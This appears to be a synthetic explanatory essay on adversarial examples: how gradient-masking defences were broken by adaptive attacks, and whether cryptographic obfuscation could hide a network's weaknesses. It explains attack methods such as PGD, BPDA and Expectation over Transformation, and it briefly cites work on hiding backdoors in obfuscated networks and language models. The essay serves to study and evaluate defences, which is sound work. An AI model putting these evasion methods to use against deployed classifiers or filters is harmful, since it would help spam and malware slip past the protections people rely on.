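# Adversarial examples: can hiding a model protect it, or is the weakness part of the model?

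## Two ways a defence can work, and the question between them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a picture of a tabby cat that an image classifier (a model that sorts images into a fixed list of classes) labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels too faint for people to notice, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini noted that nobody gains from this particular mistake. People do gain by getting spam or malicious software past a filter, and filters that rely on machine learning have the same weakness.

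Researchers have proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few held up against attacks designed specifically for them. One explanation is that the attacker can see inside the network. Anyone who holds a neural network can read its weights, the numbers set by training, and compute which changes to an input will do the most damage. A network might then be safe if its workings stayed hidden or its weak points took too long to find. The other explanation is that the weakness is part of the function the network has learned, its mapping from inputs to answers. In that case, hiding the network's workings changes little, because the attacker can still obtain its answers.

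### The first reports

The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work from 2004 on spam filters, where a few well-chosen changes of wording got a message through and left it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) turned this into a general method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They changed the input along the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which a small change moves the score fastest, and stopped at a maximum allowed distance from the original. Their main target was a detector that counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files. Parts of a PDF are hard to delete without breaking the file, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear version of the detector.

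Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. Solving that problem exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found a change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

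They also found that the examples carried over between networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they built adversarial examples against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to a separately trained one with layers of 100 units. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong. In the opposite direction, the error rate was only 6.6%. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in either network, so the size of the changes alone does not explain even the lower rate. Szegedy and his co-authors wrote of "intrinsic blind spots", and later writers have kept using "intrinsic" in this debate, with several meanings.

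### Budgets, norms and access

Measuring any of this requires a limit on what counts as a "slight" change. Under the usual definition, given by Carlini and colleagues, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the natural input x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Usually, and throughout what follows, the model must also classify x correctly.

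Two norms are commonly used to measure this distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, typical budgets are 8/255 in L∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps in a stored image) and 0.5 in L2.

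Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but they defend the definition by arguing that a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. An attacker with query access can only choose inputs and see the outputs.

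### A linear example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple linear classifier to explain why changes too small to notice can affect a model's output. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Let the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the L∞ budget be 8/255, about 0.031. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.031 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift moves the score up by 0.031 times the size of the weight, about 0.0003 on average. There are 3,072 of them, and all push the same way:

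change in score = ε × average weight size × number of inputs = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

An image with a score of −0.5 now scores about +0.46, so the classifier changes its answer. If the attacker had picked the directions by coin toss, most of the shifts would have cancelled out. With every weight of size 0.01, the typical change in score would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the change the attacker caused. This is why a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

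Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks fail for much the same reason, because their designers build them to behave almost linearly. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on that explanation. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic still shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't establish why deep networks fail.

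### Two ways to succeed

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of defence in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. One kind makes the model's answers insensitive to every change within the budget, so that no adversarial example lies nearby. The other leaves adversarial examples in place but makes finding them take too much computation. Encryption works in this second way, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can also be protected this way, though for a task they constructed for the purpose.

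Three quantities, each a share of test inputs, distinguish these possibilities. An input is "safe" if the model classifies it correctly and the attacker in question cannot change that within the budget.

- E is the share safe from any attacker, even one with unlimited computing time. For these inputs no adversarial example exists.
- W is the share safe from the best efficient attacker with white-box access, where "efficient" means limited to a feasible amount of computation.
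- Q is the share safe from the best efficient attacker with query access.

The three are always ordered E ≤ W ≤ Q. If no adversarial example exists, an efficient attacker cannot find one, so W is at least E. A white-box attacker has the weights and can run any query attack on their own copy of the model, so Q is at least W.

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, and 90 of those 95 have an adversarial example within the budget. Then E is 5%. If the best feasible search using the weights succeeds on 60 of those 90, W is 35%. The difficulty of the search protects the other 30 images, and in general this protection is W minus E. If the best attacker with query access succeeds on only 20, Q is 75%, so secrecy protects another 40 images, which is Q minus W.

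The protection secrecy gives also depends on how many queries the attacker may make. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats query access and white-box access as two ends of a scale, because as the number of queries grows without limit, the attacker learns the function exactly.

Neither difference exists for the linear classifier. An attacker who knows the weights can work out the worst change from their signs, without searching. Hiding the weights doesn't help if the attacker can see scores. The attacker can learn the constant from one query with all inputs at zero, then each weight from one further query per input, and so recover the whole classifier in 3,073 queries.

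Deep networks are far more complicated, but the search has turned out to be easy in ordinary ones. Carlini's explanation in the talk is that training already requires a gradient with respect to the weights, and the same machinery supplies a gradient with respect to the input. There is no comparable method for bugs in a compiled program, so people have to find them one at a time. For networks with no defence, W and E are therefore both close to zero at the usual budgets, and the quantity in dispute is Q.

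### What an experiment can measure

No experiment measures W or Q directly. A researcher runs a particular attack and counts the inputs that survive it. The best possible attack would do at least as well, so the count is an upper bound that a stronger attack may later lower. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack breaks a defence, while a defender has to show that none can succeed.

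*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the error can be. It re-tested a defence that cleaned up images before classifying them. Robust accuracy was 75% against the kind of attack the defence's inventors had used, but 0% against a stronger attack at the same budget. Uesato and his co-authors call the gap between a model's true error under attack and the error measured with a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. W minus E is therefore a model's obscurity to the best efficient white-box attack.

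The order of the three quantities also gives a check on the measurements. If a query attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same model, something is wrong with the white-box attack, because the best possible white-box attack must succeed at least as often as the best possible query attack. Athalye and colleagues list this among the warning signs of a bad evaluation.

### What "obfuscation" can mean

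Three different things go by this name, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

A defence has obfuscated gradients when it makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Biggio and his co-authors encountered a similar effect in 2013, though nobody had planned it. Neural networks seemed to resist their attack much better than other detectors did, because the score was almost flat around most malicious files and the search had no slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, evasion of the same networks rose sharply, which showed that the weak points had already been there.

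A secret-key defence processes each input with a secret value that the attacker is assumed not to know. LINAC, the defence by Rusu and colleagues, uses a 64-bit number as its secret. Security engineers generally accept a small secret inside a public design, as in encryption. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. A fixed random vector added to the model's output would fail the second condition, because anyone who can guess the expected output can subtract it from the actual output to get the secret. The secret may also be in hardware. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021) describes a network that passes its data through an optical processor with unknown parameters. The network also held up against query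 and transfer attacks (a transfer attack builds the adversarial example on a different model and sends it to the target). The paper acknowledges that hidden parameters could not explain this, and its experiments look for another cause.

Cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function while its code provably hides information. Because the function doesn't change, obfuscation can't create or remove adversarial examples. Adding a secret key can, because the key usually becomes part of the function. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) credits Barak and colleagues with beginning the study of one form of obfuscation in 2001, and Jain, Lin and Sahai with constructing it from well-studied hardness assumptions in 2021.

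### How strong a claim "intrinsic" is

A model's vulnerability is intrinsic if it belongs to the function the model computes, regardless of how its code is presented. The strongest claim of intrinsic vulnerability is that every classifier on a given kind of data has adversarial examples. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* proves that they are inescapable for certain classes of problems. Classifying photographs may not be one of those problems, since people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that a robust way of classifying them exists.

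A weaker version is that robust classifiers exist but no feasible amount of computation will learn one. Garg and colleagues point to constructed learning problems where this is true. The weakest version applies only to networks trained in the usual way. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a robust function, but that standard training does not require it to learn one. If they are right, changing the training should help, and the obvious candidate is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains.

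All three versions are claims that E is low, and they differ in the range of models they cover. None of them is about Q. Even a very general proof that adversarial examples exist would not show whether an attacker who cannot see inside the model could find them. Hiding the model is useless only if Q is low as well.

### If an ordinary network were perfectly obfuscated

Suppose someone took an ordinary image classifier and obfuscated it perfectly, so that its code revealed nothing beyond what its answers reveal. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes this as downgrading the attacker from white-box access to roughly query access. Obfuscation doesn't change the function, so E stays the same, as does Q, which depends only on the answers. W rises to equal Q. But the attacker has the program and can run it as often as their computers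 allow, so the relevant Q is the one for a very large number of queries.

If the real problem is that attackers can see the weights, Q is already high for the ordinary network, and obfuscation would turn a model that fails on nearly every image into one that efficient attackers can rarely fool. If the vulnerability is intrinsic and shows in the model's answers, Q is nearly as low as W, and obfuscation would gain almost nothing. Early experience favours the second prediction. In the PDF experiments, attackers who had never seen the detector trained a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled for them. Their attacks (without the extra term) succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) also reports from experience that schemes that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail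 without white-box access too.

Researchers can test this without building the obfuscator. They can attack ordinary networks using only queries, even though the code is available, and the results put an upper bound on Q. If the bound is low, hiding the code of such a network cannot protect it. A high bound would be weaker evidence that hiding the code helps, since a better attack might lower it.

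## Defences that hide the gradient

Attackers who have a network's weights usually look for adversarial examples by following the gradient. Many defences have disrupted that search without removing the adversarial examples. Almost all of these defences failed against attacks designed for them, but the attackers could see the whole defence, so their results are limited evidence about whether a properly hidden model would be protected.

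### How the search works

In the search, researchers try to increase the loss, the same measure of error that training reduces. The loss rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. A forward pass computes the loss by running the image through the network layer by layer. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and multiplies their derivatives together to produce the gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly.

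The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss, as in the linear example. In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. The standard version is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

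next image = clip(current image + α × sign of the gradient at the current image)

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the search took to converge.

### Three ways to spoil it

Researchers speak of gradient masking when a network's gradients are no help in finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues kept the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes this unavoidable, and they found three ways in which it happens:

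- Shattered gradients: some step in the defence has no derivative, or has one that is zero or misleading.
- Stochastic gradients: the defence makes random choices, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence is a long chain of computations, and the product of so many derivatives shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. If each of 100 steps halves the signal, about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left at the end.

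Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a network trained on adversarial examples from the one-step attack at a budget of 16/255. The network correctly classified 88.5% of images under that same attack, compared with 71% of unaltered images and none under PGD. In networks like this one, the loss rose steeply close to the image and then dropped again further in the same direction, so a single large step overshot the region of high loss.

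### A worked case: rounding the pixels

Bit-depth reduction, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale before the network processes the image. The rounding is meant to remove small changes.

Suppose the defence rounds brightness, which runs from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96. The output is flat except at jumps, such as the one between 111 and 112, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by this zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point.

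The adversarial examples are still there, as the linear classifier from the previous section shows. It has 3,072 inputs with weights of average size 0.01, and the attacker may move each input by 8 brightness steps. If the brightness values are spread evenly, about a quarter of them (768) lie close enough to a jump for the attacker to push them over it. Each of these changes by 32 steps after rounding, and the others don't change at all:

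change in score = 768 × (32/255) × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

The attacker gets the same 0.96 without any rounding. Only one input in four moves, but it moves four times as far.

This also explains why the remedy works. Over many pixels, rounding behaves on average like the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. Athalye and colleagues therefore kept the rounding in the forward pass, so that the loss was the real one, and treated it as the identity in the backward pass. If g is the rounding step and f is the network behind it, the approximation is:

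gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For the linear classifier, it recovers the weights, and the attacker needs only their signs. For a deep network, each step is slightly inaccurate, so the search usually takes more steps. The real operation has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, their attack on one defence failed completely, and their attack on another was many times less effective.

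The stand-in can be any smooth function close to the original, not just the identity. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used gentle ramps in place of its sudden switches from zero to one.

### Random choices and long loops

A defence that makes random choices each time it runs misleads an attacker who looks at only one set of choices. The attacker finds a change that works for that set but fails on the next. They need a change that works on average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So at each step they run the network several times with fresh random choices, average the gradients and move the input in that direction. This method is called Expectation over Transformation. Ten runs per step were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switched off neurons.

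Another defence resized each image to a random size and added random padding. Its inventors had tested it against a small, fixed set of these choices and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random samples of these choices made the larger attack practical. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and the defence still failed on every image.

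Some defences run a long loop to try to clean an image before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a model of what natural images look like, to search for a more probable image close to the input. Differentiating through the whole search is impractical, but the cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can again treat the loop as the identity when computing gradients. The attacker can also avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

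Defense-GAN, a similar defence for handwritten digits, was harder to break. Its generator could produce adversarial examples, and these needed changes only about 1.5 times as large as those that fool an undefended network. But the cleaning step was imperfect and altered these images slightly, which ruined the attack. Another attack, which computed gradients as if the cleaning step returned each image unchanged, worked on 45% of images.

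### Nine defences from one conference

These defences come from a single survey by Athalye and colleagues. It covered nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. It left out two papers that offered proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers without white-box access. One of the nine described a way to detect adversarial examples, which its inventors had not meant as a defence.

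Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially, within the limits each original paper had set. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims.

| Defence | Images | Robust accuracy in the original evaluation | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
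| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, including rounding (strongest version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

(ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.)

One result suggests that masking the gradient can make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. The new attack cut this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined model had trained against a weak attack, so it never adapted to a strong one.

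The survey covers one conference in one year, but its nine papers had all passed peer review and were not chosen for looking weak.

### Signs of a masked gradient

The survey also lists five results that should make a researcher suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without white-box access does better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although an attacker who may replace the whole picture should always win.
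- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The original paper on thermometer encoding contained one of these signs. The combined defence kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack, but 67% against adversarial examples made using another model.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), which cites eight examples, other researchers began to use it as a pass-or-fail test anyway. The paper's counterexample is a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during training how much to add. Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, with adversarial training in every case.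 Under ordinary PGD, the network with noise had a robust accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 50.9% for the same network without noise. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the 60.6% fell to 44.5%, which meant that the noise had made the network easier to fool.

This argument has a gap because Popovic and colleagues rely on the defence's original paper for the claim that it shows none of the five signs, and they don't report repeating those checks on their own models. But their main point doesn't depend on the checklist. Ordinary PGD ranked the two networks in the wrong order, and only an attack that accounted for the noise ranked them correctly. They recommend adding such an attack to the list, and they accept that the longer list will miss cases too.

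### The same pattern before and since

Attacks had also broken defensive distillation two years before the survey. This defence trains one network, then trains a second using the first's output probabilities as softened labels. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then presented three new attacks, each of which succeeded on every image. They also built adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network too.

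Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues returned to the subject in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) recall in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that by 2020, breaking a defence seemed to require patiently applying known ideas rather than finding new ones.

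The defence Zhang and colleagues examined had looked more promising than most. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers inside the network, and combines them with a voting rule that discounts extreme scores. Its gradients also seemed meaningful. An attacker who started from a blank image and adjusted it towards the class "cat" got an image with cat-like features, as researchers had previously seen with robust models.

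Zhang and colleagues first checked the original evaluation by planting adversarial examples. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then ran the original attack, which found the planted example only 60% of the time. An attack that fails this test is too weak, though one that passes may still not be strong enough.

They then built a stronger attack from existing methods. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, AutoAttack (a standard package of three gradient attacks and one query attack) left a robust accuracy of 61.8%. PGD with 500 steps lowered it to 54.0%. Next they made adversarial examples on a copy of the network that replaced the voting rule with a plain average, and testing these on the real network lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and longer runs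 with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14% overall.

These figures come from 100 test images, so they could be off by a few points. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, spotted the bug, and the figures above are from the corrected version.

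Weight-space classifiers are a newer case, though they were not designed as a defence. They fit a small network to map each image's positions to brightness, then classify the image from that network's parameters. A gradient attack has to pass back through the optimisation loop that does the fitting. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) found that PGD through the whole loop, at a budget of 8/256, left 91.5% accuracy on MNIST and 67% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. When they treated the loop as the identity on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 9.2% and 16.3% respectively.

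The size of that drop is doubtful. The new attack did almost as well with half the budget and hardly better with four times as much (7.6% on MNIST), which is close to the last of the five warning signs. The MNIST results are also about what random guessing among ten digits would give. AutoAttack provides better evidence. At 32/256 it reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 5%, where PGD through the loop had left 48%. At that budget, at least, the gradient kept PGD from finding adversarial examples that another attack could find.

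Researchers now try to avoid obfuscating gradients when they design defences. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) present A3, a module that rescales the signals inside an adversarially trained network. They kept every step differentiable because an earlier defence, which let only the strongest signals through, had turned out to obfuscate its gradients. Differentiability helps, but Athalye and colleagues had noted that differentiable operations can also mislead a gradient search.

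To show that A3 doesn't mask gradients, Gonçalves and colleagues check that attacks get stronger with more steps and with a larger budget, and that white-box attacks beat a query attack. The 2022 counterexample shows why such checks can't rule out masking. On CIFAR-10, A3 improved a standard network's robust accuracy by 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. The smaller gain may be real, but A3's robustness is unproven because the paper reports no attack designed against A3, and AutoAttack alone had badly overestimated the robustness of the multi-resolution defence.

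### Whether secure hiding would fail too

Under the new attacks, each of the four defences in the table kept an accuracy of 9% or lower, so E, the share of inputs safe from any attacker, is at most 9%. The defences had therefore not removed the weakness. Because the attacks were efficient, the same limit applies to W, the share safe from efficient white-box attackers, and the defences had not made the weakness hard to find either.

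The attackers in these experiments had full access to the model, so the results don't show that hiding a model's workings is pointless. In the 2018 survey, they lacked only the random numbers drawn at test time. The defences blocked one way of calculating the gradient, but the attackers used their access to calculate it another way. To treat a rounding step as the identity, for example, an attacker has to know where the rounding happens and be able to compute gradients in the network behind it. Zhang and colleagues needed a working copy of the network with a different voting rule.

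Cryptographic obfuscation aims to do far more than hide the gradient. It would have to defeat every efficient method of exploiting the code, including methods nobody has thought of yet, and none of these studies tested anything like it. In some cases, they didn't test even partial secrecy. After talking to the inventors of the image transformations, Athalye and colleagues mention that one transformation might hold up better if the attacker didn't know exactly how it rebuilt an image from patches.

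Attacking a model also takes far less computation, relative to using it, than breaking encryption does. Nobody would trust an encryption key that took only 100 times longer to guess than to use. Shor and colleagues treat the time needed to attack a weight-space classifier as a practical barrier, since attacking an image took 100 times as long as classifying it. But their attack had 100 steps, and a 100-step attack on any network has to run that network at least 100 times. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of protection outright, arguing that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

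Some of the evidence counts against hiding, because a few of the attacks made little use of the target's internals. Adversarial examples made on a different network fooled the distilled network. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector in the 2018 survey and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the underlying classifier. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Gomes also tried a query attack on the network that had scored 88.5% against the one-step attack, and its accuracy fell to 1%. Obfuscating that network's code, however securely, could not have protected it. For most of the other broken defences, the studies report no strong attack restricted to queries, so nobody knows how much protection secrecy would have added.

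## What cryptographic obfuscation of a network would hide

The defences in the previous section hid only the gradient. Cryptographers have aimed for an obfuscator that hides everything about a program except what anyone could learn by running it. No method of hiding a network's code could hide more, so the limits of this ideal obfuscation also apply to every weaker method.

### The virtual black box

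*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, revising a 2001 paper) gives the standard definition. An obfuscator turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function. O(P) may be larger and slower than P, but only polynomially, which means that its size is at most a fixed power of P's size. O(P) must also be a "virtual black box", which means that whatever an efficient attacker can compute from O(P), another efficient algorithm, called the simulator, can compute by only sending inputs to P and reading the outputs.

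Nobody ever has to run the simulator. Its existence proves that the code gave the attacker nothing that queries could not have given. In the weakest version of the definition, the attacker A tries to answer a yes-or-no question about the program, and the simulator S must answer "yes" almost equally often:

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with queries to P = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Negligible" means shrinking faster than one divided by any power of the program's size.

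This version is too weak to protect a classifier. For an ordinary network, the simulator can always answer yes to "Does this image have an adversarial example?" and nearly always be correct, but that doesn't help anyone find the example. A defender needs a stronger version, in which the attacker tries to produce an output with a certain relation to the program. Here the output is a changed image x′, and the relation is that x′ lies within ε of the original and P misclassifies it.

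Barak and colleagues also describe this stronger version and explain why no obfuscator can satisfy it for every relation. The attacker can always output the obfuscated program itself, which agrees with P on all inputs. If P is hard to learn from queries, no simulator can produce such a program. But this objection is about copying programs, and a defender who cares only about adversarial examples needs the condition to hold just for the relation between a network and its adversarial examples.

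### Why the gain is at most Q minus W

Suppose an obfuscator satisfies the condition for that relation. Let W* be the share of inputs safe from the best efficient attacker who holds the obfuscated network.

Every query attack still works on the obfuscated network, so W* can't be higher than Q. The simulator gives the opposite limit. It turns any attack on the obfuscated code into a query attack with almost the same success rate, so W* can't be noticeably lower than Q either. W* therefore equals Q, and obfuscation has gained:

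W* − W = Q − W

E doesn't change, because the function doesn't.

The upper limit, W* ≤ Q, holds whenever the program still computes the same function and the attacker can run it freely, so it applies to every method of hiding code, including those nobody has invented yet.

Q also depends on what the program outputs. A developer may publish a network that prints only the winning label, but anyone who can read the code can also read the score behind it. Obfuscation could hide the scores if the obfuscated program includes the step that turns scores into a label. The procedure in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* obfuscates the network that computes a score between 0 and 1 and applies the threshold afterwards, so an attacker could still read the score. Moving the threshold into the obfuscated program would limit the attacker to labels, which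 might raise Q.

### Why no obfuscator works for every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can produce a virtual black box for every program, even under the weak yes-or-no definition. Their proof starts with two small programs that share two secret random strings, α and β:

- Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

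Someone who can only send queries will almost certainly see only zeros. To get any other output from C, they would have to guess α, and a guess at a 128-bit α succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Getting a 1 from D is just as hard, because they would have to submit a program that returns β on α.

Someone who holds the obfuscated programs can run D with C as its input. However scrambled C is, it still returns β on α, so D returns 1. If C were replaced with a program that always returns zeros, D would return 0. The holder of the code can therefore distinguish two cases that look the same to someone with only query access. Combining C and D, with a switch to choose between them, gives a single program that no obfuscator can turn into a virtual black box.

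The full proof is harder because it also covers circuits, programs written as fixed arrangements of logic gates. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so an obfuscated circuit may be too large to feed into itself. Barak and colleagues solve this problem with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For the circuits they construct, an attacker can recover the original source code from any program that computes the same function, so even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time would fail.

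The result also holds for shallow circuits made of threshold gates, if widely believed assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring are true. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on, so it resembles a simple artificial neuron. Restricting the obfuscator to shallow neural networks therefore wouldn't make the general guarantee achievable.

But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It relies on a program that contains a test for its own secret, and there is no reason for an ordinary image classifier to contain such a test. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is impossible to obfuscate.

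### The weaker guarantee

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof doesn't rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Take two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input. After obfuscation, no efficient attacker should be able to tell which of the two the obfuscator started from:

|Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

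Indistinguishability obfuscation hides which of several equivalent programs the owner wrote. It does not directly limit how much the obfuscated program reveals about the function. For instance, an obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the function. It would turn equivalent circuits of the same size into the same circuit, which fully satisfies the definition. Yet that circuit might be readable, and its adversarial examples might be easy to compute.

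The guarantee is still stronger than it looks. Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides differences between programs as well as any other obfuscator does, if the programs are first padded to a suitable size. A similar argument works for adversarial examples.

Suppose someone could rewrite a network as an equivalent program, R, in which adversarial examples are hard to find. The owner doesn't know R, but pads the original network to the same size and obfuscates it. If an attack works on the result, it must work about equally often on an obfuscated copy of R. Otherwise, someone could use its success rate, which is easy to measure by running the program on the changed images, to tell which program had been obfuscated. Anyone who had R could therefore obfuscate it and use the same attack to find adversarial examples in R, which contradicts the assumption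 that they are hard to find.

It follows that iO protects a network at least as well as the best equivalent program of the same size would:

W ≤ W of the best equivalent program ≤ W* ≤ Q

If some program of that size is a virtual black box for adversarial examples, iO hides them equally well and W* reaches Q. But iO doesn't guarantee that such a program exists. If every program of feasible size that computes the function reveals its adversarial examples, the obfuscated one will too, and W* could be as low as W.

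### Building it, and what it costs

For years, every proposed construction of iO depended on a new assumption made up for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction based on four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons:

- Learning with errors: if someone adds a small error to each of many linear equations in secret numbers, the results look random.
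- Learning parity with noise: the same holds if most equations are exact and a few have errors of any size.
- A simple pseudorandom generator: some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- A version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is about the difficulty of recognising certain products hidden in exponents. It has to hold in two linked mathematical groups.

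If all four hold even against attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than a full exponential, then iO exists for every circuit of polynomial size.

Anyone with an obfuscator for circuits could also apply it to neural networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors*, which is mainly about how a developer could hide a backdoor in an obfuscated network, shows how to do this by converting a network into a circuit and back. The circuits would be large. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes roughly 300 logic gates, so even the linear classifier with 3,072 weights needs about a million gates before obfuscation.

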